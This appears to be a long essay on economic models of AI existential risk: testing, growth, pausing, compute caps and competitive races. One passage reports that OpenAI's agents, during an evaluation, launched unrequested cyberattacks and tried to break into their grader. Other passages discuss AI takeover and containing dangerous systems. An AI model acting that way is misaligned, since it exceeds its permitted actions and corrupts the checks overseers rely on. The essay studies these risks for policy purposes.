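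Trusting a weak test too much can be worse than having no test. If the chance of danger is 30 percent, launching has an expected value of −50, and a company without a test should leave the system unused. Suppose the company instead waits a year for a test that it believes is perfect but that catches only a quarter of dangerous systems. It will launch the system if it passes, so the plan has an expected loss of 19. A company that knew how weak the test was would not launch even after a pass.

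Experience can mislead in the same way. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show that when harms are rare and extreme, years without a disaster can keep a developer just optimistic enough to continue, with potentially unlimited losses to society. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster lower P from 20 to 8 percent, because a harmful technology is assumed to have a 5 percent chance of causing one each year. If that chance were really 0.5 percent, P should fall only to 18 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a hard limit on development, which the regulator raises only when its own evidence improves.

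The gain from early adoption in Gans's model comes from being able to withdraw a harmful AI in the second period. If the first serious harm kills everyone, there is no second period, so society can learn from using the AI only if smaller accidents happen first. Limiting a trial to a few users may not limit the damage if a single copy of the system could escape and spread.

This objection is much weaker against tests in a secure laboratory. In the simple example, if a dangerous system had a 10 percent chance of escaping during the perfect test, waiting would still be worth 74.75, three times as much as launching now.

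A company may also ignore what it learns. In the formula 0.95 × (25 + 60c), c is therefore the share of dangerous systems that the test catches and the company then holds back. If the test catches half of them and the company holds back half of those, c is 25 percent and waiting is worth 38 instead of 52.25. For this reason, Bostrom makes the value of testing depend on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

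Developers have several reasons not to act on bad news. A developer that is sure its system is safe will treat a failure as a false alarm. Gans observes that by the time a harm appears, the industry may be so committed to one design that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. He suggests funding alternative designs early, so that a regulator who receives bad news has another design to approve. Mandatory approval takes the decision away from the developer, but the regulator will face pressure too, especially if a rival company or country is about to launch.

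## When economic growth itself pays for safety

Each year of delay carries some danger even without new AI, because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already threaten humanity. Slower growth may also postpone the time when people are rich enough to pay for better protection. Some economists therefore argue that a general slowdown could make an existential catastrophe more likely.

### Richer societies want more protection

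The argument builds on Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), a model in which inventors can work on ordinary goods or on life-saving technologies. With γ above 1, the value of a year of life rises so much faster than consumption that society should move more and more inventors from ordinary goods to life-saving technologies. Jones finds that the best rate of consumption growth may be far below the fastest possible rate, and in some cases zero.

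Rich countries seem to be moving in this direction. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2024) points out that health has taken a rising share of research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. These are only correlations, though, and most health spending protects individual patients. The small budget for asteroid defence suggests that people are less willing to pay for protection that everyone shares.

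### Why risk could rise and then fall

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, drew a more surprising conclusion. If wealth leads people to buy safety, faster growth could bring that safety sooner. Leopold Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell. In their December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let A stand for the level of technology, which grows at rate g and sets the most that people could consume. Society gives up a share s of that for safety, including whatever it loses by banning dangerous products, and consumes c = A × (1 − s). The yearly hazard rate is

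h = h₀ × A^α × (1 − s)^β,

where h₀ is a constant. If technology advances by 1 percent and s stays the same, the hazard rises by α percent. If people give up 1 percent of their consumption, it falls by β percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society that froze its consumption and put all further gains into safety would become safer over time.

The best s follows from weighing the last sacrifice. Giving up 1 percent of consumption costs 1 percent of c × u′(c), which equals c^(1−γ). It also lowers the hazard by β percent, which is worth β percent of h × V, where V is the value of humanity's future. Setting the two equal gives

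h = c^(1−γ)/(β × V).

While people are poor, even the first sacrifice does more harm than good, so s is zero and the hazard rises with technology. Once safety spending starts, the hazard follows the formula and falls as people get richer. With γ = 2 and V near its upper limit, each doubling of consumption halves the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution first grows and then shrinks as countries develop. Such a curve would give an economic reason to expect the danger to fall after a "time of perils", as Thorstad's opponents hope.

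Lasting survival is possible only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total, so a falling hazard isn't enough by itself. The total is finite if γ is above 1. With log utility (γ = 1), the hazard eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years that have passed, so the total grows without limit and catastrophe is certain in the end. The same is true if γ is below 1, because the hazard then levels off above zero.

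Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set γ at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2, and both technology growth and the discount rate at 2 percent a year. These values give roughly the following path.

| Year | Potential consumption given up for safety | Consumption, as a multiple of 2024's | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
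| 1949 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0.11% |
| 2049 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 2099 | 45% | 2.4 | 0.14% |
| 2149 | 70% | 3.6 | 0.11% |
| 2249 | 90% | 7.6 | 0.07% |

In the model, humanity has a 65 percent chance, from 2024 onwards, of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. People in 2149 give up about 70 percent of what they could consume for the sake of safety. Society spends nothing on safety before 2049, but this is an artefact of the formula, which makes the first dollar of protection barely more productive than later ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this is unappealing and note that under a different formula, spending could start while the hazard is still rising.

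According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers the 2020 version the best argument for a time of perils. He objects, however, that it ties danger to consumption, while the worst risks probably come from technology. The 2024 formula meets this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology, A. It still requires β to be larger than α, and nobody has measured whether it is. For example, the recipe for a deadly virus, once public, might stay dangerous however much consumption people gave up. If β is no larger than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, however fast the economy grows.

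### What slowing down does to the total

The danger at each level of technology is the hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends at that level. Faster progress shortens that time. If progress stopped, the world would be stuck at a high level of risk, as Aschenbrenner argued in *Securing posterity* (Works in Progress). At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. Going back to a safer time wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower. People would then have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

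In the simulation, a sudden leap of ten years' progress would avoid a hazard of about 1.1 percent and raise the chance of survival from 65 to 65.7 percent. If the leap itself carried a one-time risk of more than 1.1 percent, that would cancel this small gain.

The simulation includes state hazard, which builds up over time, but not step hazard, which comes with each advance and which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Suppose a new technology takes ten years to reach at the normal pace, with a state hazard of 0.4 percent a year and step hazards totaling 6 percent.

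| Pace | Years | State hazard | Step hazard | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 8% | 6% | 13.1% |
| Normal | 10 | 4% | 6% | 9.5% |
| Double | 5 | 2% | 6% | 7.7% |

Halving the pace doubles the exposure to state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so the total hazard rises from 10 to 14 percent. The slower pace is safer only if other improvements cut that total by more than 29 percent in the meantime. Safety research, better treaties or vaccines could do that.

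Unlike slowing down, stopping for good avoids the hazard of dangerous steps altogether, because society never takes them. If the present were perfectly safe and all the danger came from new steps, stopping would be the safest choice. Both assumptions hold in Jones's growth model, so its planner eventually switches the AI off.

### What would make faster growth more dangerous

Step hazard may depend on speed, because a laboratory that tries to do two years of work in one may skip checks or miss warnings. Suppose doubling the pace multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ. The table above uses ζ = 1, so doubling the pace doubles the rate but halves the time the steps take, leaving the total step hazard unchanged. With ζ = 2, the step hazards add up to 3 percent at half pace and 12 percent at double pace, and the risk of catastrophe is 10.4 percent and 13.1 percent respectively. The safest pace is then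 about 18 percent below normal.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Above it, they have to choose between wealth and safety. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM, the safest rate can be finite if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

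A government that responds to the danger can make high speed less harmful. If safety spending is already under way and the government chooses it optimally, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β and γ both at 2, the limit is 3. Doubling the pace could then multiply the yearly hazard almost eightfold if safety spending stayed the same, and total risk would still fall once spending adjusted. The extra spending would keep the actual yearly hazard from doubling, and the world would spend half as long at each level of technology. This result relies on protection that covers every experiment under way at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is not a thorough study of step hazard.

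The case for growth is weaker if safety improves with time rather than wealth. Courts, treaties and public understanding, for example, may well develop at a pace that money can't change much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard, or annual risk of catastrophe, is proportional to technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time in years. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, all future hazards add up to 2 percent, and humanity has a 98 percent chance of lasting survival. If technology grows in proportion to 1 + t raised to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, although the cumulative chance of it would take nearly 1,300 years to reach one half.

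Wealth also doesn't help if nobody acts on the danger. With α = 1 and no safety spending, the simulated hazard keeps rising and catastrophe is certain at any positive growth rate, but faster growth brings it forward. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 135 years when technology grows at 2 percent a year, and after about 84 years when it grows at 4 percent. Growiec and Prettner raise an AI-specific version of this problem. If an AI's values become fixed before people realise that growth is making the world more dangerous, safety spending may never start, however rich the world becomes.

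### Is faster science worth the danger?

Clancy, then a research fellow at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, asks a narrower question and uses more data. Better scientific institutions would make people richer and healthier, but they might also let terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy first estimates the benefits of science for income and health. In the preferred model, these benefits mean that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Clancy then adds a permanent increase in the yearly death rate, starting when science makes such viruses possible. Faster science makes both the benefits and the higher death rate arrive sooner.

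If extinction is impossible, faster science remains worthwhile as long as it raises the yearly risk of death by less than about 0.15 percentage points, or around 12 million additional deaths a year at today's population. To judge whether the danger is that large, Clancy uses a forecasting tournament in which 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts, debated 59 questions about long-run risks. Superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance, and experts a 10.25 percent chance, that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. Clancy converts forecasts of this kind into yearly death rates and finds them well below the break-even level.

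The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model with the experts' estimate, speeding up science is a mistake if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Even with a 20 percent extinction risk every century, as in Thorstad's example, the future is worth 400 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' estimate, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for speeding up science to be a mistake. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament can't show who is right about an event that has never happened.

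Clancy also considers the possibility that AI will soon provide defences against engineered viruses, whatever happens in university laboratories. In that case, grants that speed up biology would hasten the weapons but not the defences. The study leaves out dangers from AI itself because companies outside academic science drive most AI progress, so its break-even figures don't show how fast AI should advance.

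### A theory of centuries and a transition of months

In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, a commenter asked why many of the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100 years. The mismatch has since grown. Gan models a transition that lasts only 18 months, while in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation about two thirds of the danger after 2024 lies more than a century ahead.

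Rising wealth lowers the hazard too slowly to matter much during an 18-month transition. Once safety spending has started, the simulated hazard eventually falls at one fifth of the growth rate. At that pace, growth of 2 percent a year would reduce the hazard by 0.6 percent over the 18 months, and even growth of 30 percent a year would reduce it by less than 9 percent. Gan assumes that safety research halves the hazard every eight months, which would reduce it by nearly 80 percent over the same period.

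People might also spend more on safety in advance because they expect AI to make the future better. In Jones's growth model with γ = 2, AI-driven growth raises the value of the future by only about 5 percent. Under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula with β = 2, that increase would lower the hazard by roughly 3 percent.

The danger a delay adds depends on when it happens. Before the dangerous AI exists, a year's delay exposes the world to the simulation's background hazard of about 0.1 percent. If launching the AI carries a 5 percent risk, safety research needs to cut that risk by only a fiftieth during the year to offset the delay. If a dangerous system is already running with a hazard of 1 percent a month, a year's delay carries a risk of about 11 percent, and research has to achieve far more.

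A pause in frontier AI also differs from the slowdown that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study, in which all technologies slow together. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technologies. They also say their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

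The model does count against giving up advanced AI forever. If AI could compress the next century of progress into a decade without otherwise adding to the danger, it would avoid about nine tenths of the century's hazard in the simulation. A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would accept a one-time risk of up to about 12 percent for that reduction. The same planner would also wait three years for a safer system, because the wait would add only about 0.3 percentage points of risk.

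## Spending and delay in one model

Jones works out how much to spend on protection against a danger that strikes on a fixed date, and Bostrom works out how long to wait if safety research progresses at a fixed speed. But the value of spending depends on the length of the delay, and vice versa. A year's delay protects nobody if researchers can't use it, and a large safety budget achieves little if dangerous systems arrive before the research is done. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* combines the two choices in a model of one laboratory. The laboratory divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research, while a regulator decides how far to slow it down.

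### The proposals behind the model

People in the AI industry now use the word "pacing" for slowing the improvement of the most capable systems without necessarily stopping it. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) described four ways to do it within the United States:

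1. Companies stop improving their best models for a time, for example by using all their chips to serve customers.
2. Companies give minimum shares of compute to customers (70 percent, say) and to safety research whose results they must publish (25 percent).
3. Companies may use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to help with AI research.
4. Each company must keep its existential risk below a limit, such as 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

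Publication is meant to prevent cheating, because a company that used its safety chips for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. In Amodei's view, a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, but still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

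The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay AI that outperforms top human experts by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay such AI by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland welcomes both but doubts they go far enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown.

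To judge between them, we need to know how much safety a month of delay adds. The AI Futures Project gave only a worked example, in which development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. In the same example, a good system of risk limits would cut this to about 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. Gan builds the model around those two numbers.

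### How the laboratory turns time into protection

Like Gan's calculation of whose compute should go to safety, the model covers the 18 months from automated programming to AI that surpasses the best experts, and it starts with half of all chips in capability research and 5 percent in safety. The laboratory's stock of chips doubles every six months. Because stronger AI also speeds up capability research, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

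Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, K, which protects against all later danger:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−K).

Gan assumes that state hazard and step hazard are equal at full speed and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the progress. Total hazard is only 0.0047 a month when the transition begins, but it reaches 1.20 by the time the final AI is ready. If a hazard that high lasted a whole month, the chance of catastrophe would be 70 percent.

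With 5 percent of the chips in safety research, K grows by 0.0861 a month, and each month's growth removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Half of that growth needs no additional chips, because staff also learn by studying the AI that customers already use. The other half rises with the square root of the share of chips in safety research, so raising that share from 5 to 100 percent makes K grow only 2.74 times as fast.

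### What a month of waiting is worth

Suppose the laboratory stops improving its AI for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done. Let H be the total hazard still ahead, h the monthly hazard of the AI that already exists, and k the knowledge that a month of safety research adds. That knowledge removes about a fraction k of everything still ahead. Meanwhile the world lives with the existing AI for one more month. The pause therefore lowers total hazard by about

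k × H − h.

At the start, H is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75 percent risk, and h is 0.00235, so the first month is worth

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

A one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent. A twelve-month pause removes less than twelve times as much hazard, because each month of research leaves less for the next to remove. It removes as much as (1 − e^(−12k))/k = 7.48 months would at the initial rate of 0.117 per month, which is 7.48 × 0.117 = 0.875. The remaining hazard is 0.511, which gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

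Gan chose k to reproduce the 40 percent, so that figure is not a finding. The AI Futures Project's example was also about a different policy, a system of risk limits, which Gan treats as equivalent to a year's pause. The formula is a good guide to how time, research and danger are related, but the 0.0861 is still a guess.

The value of a pause depends heavily on what the laboratory does with its chips during it. The table applies the same calculation to other uses of the chips, assuming the laboratory returns to its old pace and usual safety share after the pause.

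| What happens during the pause | Value of the first month | A pause helps until | Risk after a 12-month pause | Pause that lowers the risk to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | −0.002 | Never | 76% | None |
| All chips serve customers | 0.057 | Month 14.8 | 57% | None |
| 5% of chips stay in safety research | 0.117 | Month 15.9 | 40% | 47 months |
| Capability research's chips move to safety | 0.255 | Month 16.7 | 15% | 19 months |
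| All chips move to safety | 0.324 | Month 16.9 | 9% | 15 months |

Extra safety research can replace a great deal of waiting. Moving the capability researchers' chips to safety cuts the pause needed for a 5 percent risk from almost four years to 19 months. If all the chips serve customers, no pause is long enough to reach that target, because people learn so slowly that the danger from the existing AI adds up to more than 5 percent. The laboratory could also raise the safety share from 5 to 25 percent without slowing down, by taking chips from customers. The risk would then fall to 46 percent, a reduction three times as large as that from a year's pause with the capability researchers' chips moved to safety.

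These figures give some support to both Amodei and Lifland. At the usual safety share, delay would greatly lower the risk, from 75 percent to 40 percent with one extra year and 18 percent with two. But 18 percent is still not very small, and at that share no pause at the start can bring the risk below 2.7 percent.

A pause stops helping at month 15.9, even though two thirds of the hazard is still ahead. By then H has fallen from 1.386 to about 0.93, so a month of safety research removes about 0.08 of hazard. But keeping the AI on for another month also adds about 0.08, some 35 times as much as at the start, because the AI is now far more capable. A laboratory that became alarmed at this point would do better to switch the AI off than to pause, but the model leaves out that option.

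### Whether to pause now or later

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when going too fast is most dangerous and stronger AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main case, pausing immediately is better because the knowledge gained during the pause makes all later development safer, and existing AI is still fairly harmless.

A later pause can be better because stronger AI may make safety research more productive, and because what researchers learn from a weak AI may not apply to a strong one. Gan tests both effects with a 12-month pause in which the chips used for capability research go to safety research instead.

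| Productivity of safety research by the end, relative to the start | Share of early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts immediately | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Neither reason alone justifies more than a short wait. Together they move the best time to start the pause to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only three percentage points. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the best time would be month 26, and waiting would lower the risk by six points. The risk depends much more on how well early knowledge carries over. If half of it is lost, the risk after an immediate pause doubles.

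Bostrom's best plans, by contrast, often put the pause at the end, once the system is finished. The two models disagree because they assume different values for the terms in k × H − h. Bostrom assumes that safety progress becomes at least seven times as fast once researchers can study the real system, whereas Gan's most favourable case is a tripling. In Bostrom's basic model the system also does no harm before launch, so h is zero and holding it back loses nothing.

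The second assumption now looks doubtful. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to break into the system grading them. The incident helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. A laboratory that plans to do its safety research on a finished but dangerous system needs very good reasons to think it can contain that system.

### Promising a limit on risk and a limit on delay

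A government that slows its own companies will want to limit the danger without falling behind a rival. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. Gan therefore allows every stage of development to arrive up to 12 months late. Gan also caps the total hazard for three companies at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent each.

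The regulator must make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Gan expresses productivity as a multiple of the fitted value, at which K grows by 0.0861 a month with the usual share of chips. The lowest value at which any rule could keep both promises follows in three steps:

1. Without safety knowledge, the final AI would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Research has to halve it 5.8 times.
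2. At the fitted productivity, with every chip in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. All of them together take 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 more. That leaves 30 months, so productivity must be at least 17.2/30 = 0.57 of the fitted value.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because reaching it would require using no chips to build the AI. In Gan's practical plan, the laboratory uses every chip for safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so capability research needs only an eighth of them instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

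The plan has to build more knowledge than the minimum calculation allows for, because development brings step hazard as well as state hazard and doubles the danger at the last stage. K must reach 4.74 instead of 4.05. Learning runs at 2.74 times the usual speed for 12 months and 2.59 times for 18, so at the fitted productivity K would reach

0.0861 × (12 × 2.74 + 18 × 2.59) = 6.85.

The plan therefore works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value (4.74/6.85). Gan can't say whether some other plan would work if productivity were between 0.57 and 0.69 times that value.

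| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it promise both limits? | Services that customers lose over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, after 12 months of learning | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, after 7.5 months of learning | 4.1% | 8% |

The last two rows show the potential value of better evidence about safety research. A regulator who could rule out all values below the fitted one would need a shorter learning period and could leave customers 39 percent of the chips during development. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of five years' services instead of 13 percent.

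The 13 percent figure understates the burden of the cautious plan, which would leave customers with no services for 30 months. The loss looks small over five years only because AI services grow so fast that, at full speed, five years of them are worth nearly 14 times the first two. A company with no customers for 30 months would have trouble paying its staff, let alone doubling its chips every six months, as the model assumes. If its stock of chips stopped growing during the year of learning, capability research would still need half of the chips afterwards, and the plan would require a productivity of about 0.78. Even under the 4.1 percent plan, customers would lose about half of the first two years' services.

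The minimum productivity also depends on how long the rival takes to catch up. It is 0.72 with a six-month lead, 0.57 with a one-year lead, and 0.41 with a two-year lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lead in months understates the American advantage, since the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Gan leaves the rival's own decisions to separate papers.

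If half of early knowledge is lost as AI advances, learning first works only if productivity is more than 1.07 times the fitted value. That value is based on the guess that a year's pause would lower the risk to 40 percent. If the guess were 60 percent, even a laboratory that used all its chips for safety research would need about 31.5 months to meet the same limit on danger, and no plan could satisfy both promises.

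A lower full-speed risk reduces the minimum only if the limit on danger stays fixed. When Gan reruns the model with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, the minimum is 0.57 each time, because the limit shrinks in proportion to the risk. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and the limit stayed at 0.0492 a month, the minimum would fall to about 0.2.

### Limiting the danger or limiting the chips

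A monthly limit on the hazard can still allow a high total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The learning-first plan is much safer because its hazard stays well below the limit for most of that time.

A laboratory that slows down whenever it reaches the limit may do worse, because a modest hazard that lasts for years can add up to more risk than a high one that lasts for months. In Gan's simulation, the laboratory moves the chips it saves into safety research. If that research is as productive as the fitted value, the laboratory finishes a year late. If it is half as productive, the laboratory finishes 25 months late and the total risk is nearly seven percentage points higher than at full speed. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the delay is 52 months and the risk is 20 points higher. These comparisons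 keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

Fixed shares of compute have the opposite weakness. They fix the dates but leave the risk uncertain, because capability research gets the same chips however well safety research is going. Gan tests a rule that gives 7.7 percent of chips to capability research, 25 percent to safety research and the rest to serving customers. This rule also delays the final AI by a year, and at the fitted productivity it lowers the risk from 75 to 16 percent. Gan then tries ten versions of the model that differ in how productive safety research is, how well knowledge lasts and whether danger continues after development ends. When each rule is adjusted to delay the final AI by a year, the compute shares lower the risk by between 15 and 71 percentage points, while the monthly limit's effect ranges from lowering it by 74 points to raising it by 24.

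Assessors would also have to measure the danger, which the laboratory and regulator in Gan's model can do perfectly. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would be under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before, but with official approval. In August, the AI Futures Project had called risk limits its best guess at the ideal system, but said they would be hard to run well.

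It now prefers limits on chips. Dean and Larsen propose capping capability research at 15 percent of companies' compute, with auditors checking how the compute is used. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of fastest AI progress by a year, but think the cap alone would most likely not prevent an AI takeover. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and rates combining the two as the best option.

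Gan's results support waiting periods less strongly. A rule that lets a company use only older models for its research slows the company most near the end, when AI is improving fastest and each extra month is most dangerous. In the main case, a rule strict enough to cause a year's delay lowers the risk by only 7 points. The reduction is 36 points if safety research becomes more productive as the laboratory's total compute grows, because the extra months then come when research achieves the most. Whether safety research does become more productive in this way is unsettled, and the case for a late pause depends on it too.

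Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit was designed for regulators who don't know how dangerous a technology is. In Gan's model, the regulator knows the danger but doesn't know how well research can reduce it, which is much harder to learn by watching the technology in use.

### If safety research achieves nothing

Slowing down increases the risk if safety research has no effect. The compute shares described above make capability research about 2.5 times slower at first, so state hazard builds up for longer and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent. A rule that forces companies to use older models for research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the added time comes near the end.

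Yet a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, although nobody learns anything from it. The reason is that the laboratory keeps acquiring chips while it waits. By the end of the year it has four times as many, and in Gan's model this makes capability research twice as fast. The rest of the work then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the most dangerous AI exists in an unfinished state for less time. (The 76 percent in the table of pauses assumes no such catching up.)

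The pause adds 12 months with the first AI, at a hazard of 0.00235 a month, and the faster progress afterwards saves more:

0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173.

The total hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. If the pause starts later, the world has to live with more dangerous AI during it. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, and one that starts at month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

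Many people fear this fast restart and call the stockpile of chips a compute overhang. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers a policy that adjusts the pace of development as circumstances change.

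Whether the overhang is dangerous depends on how much the step hazard rises with speed. Gan assumes that doubling the pace doubles the monthly step hazard. If it quadrupled the hazard instead, a rough calculation with Gan's figures suggests that the early pause would raise the risk by nearly 3 points rather than lower it by 4.7. The pause would stop helping once doubling the pace roughly tripled the hazard.

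The overhang matters less if safety research works. Suppose the laboratory moves its capability research chips to safety research for the first 12 months, then returns to capability research with its usual half of all chips. At the fitted productivity, the risk is about 20 percent with Gan's assumption about speed and 24 percent with the more pessimistic one. If the regulator instead holds the laboratory to its original schedule after the pause, the risk is 15 percent, and the final AI arrives about seven months later. A pause should therefore end with a limit on capability research, because the extra chips are dangerous only if the laboratory uses them to speed up that research.

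That limit may be the hardest part to enforce. After a year's wait, the laboratory would have to keep capability research to an eighth of its chips, though using half would let it finish much sooner. A limit on chips would also fail to stop progress that needs few chips. The AI Futures Project points out that during a pause companies could stockpile training data, and that their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. For international agreements, where the stockpile could grow for years, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction".

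## How competition changes spending and waiting

In the models so far, one planner or regulator decides how much to spend and how long to wait, but several companies in several countries are building AI. Each company bears the full cost of its caution, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion counts only what its shareholders would lose in a catastrophe. A $1 billion safety project is then worth funding only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000. For the United States as a whole, a reduction of 3 in 10 million is enough. The company would therefore reject projects up to 3,000 times as effective as the weakest one the country should fund.

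Economists call this gap an externality. Competition adds another reason to hurry, because a careful company may lose the market to a faster rival.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

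Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times its safety level. The lower safety harms the team only if it wins, which has a probability of 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a probability of disaster of

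P = 1 − μ/(e × n),

or zero if μ is at least e × n. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to be the winner whose carelessness matters. The formulas give these risks when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

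Halving the enmity would cut the 60 percent risk to 20 percent.

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk here because teams cut corners when they know they are weak or that a rival is close. People may behave similarly. In the two-player game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. But knowledge can also lower the risk if teams learn that they are too far apart for cutting corners to help. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that later work found that revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in very fierce races that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners.

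The effect of extra teams is also disputed. If teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who all face disaster if unsafe activity crosses an unknown threshold. In its model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless.

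### What makes laboratories race

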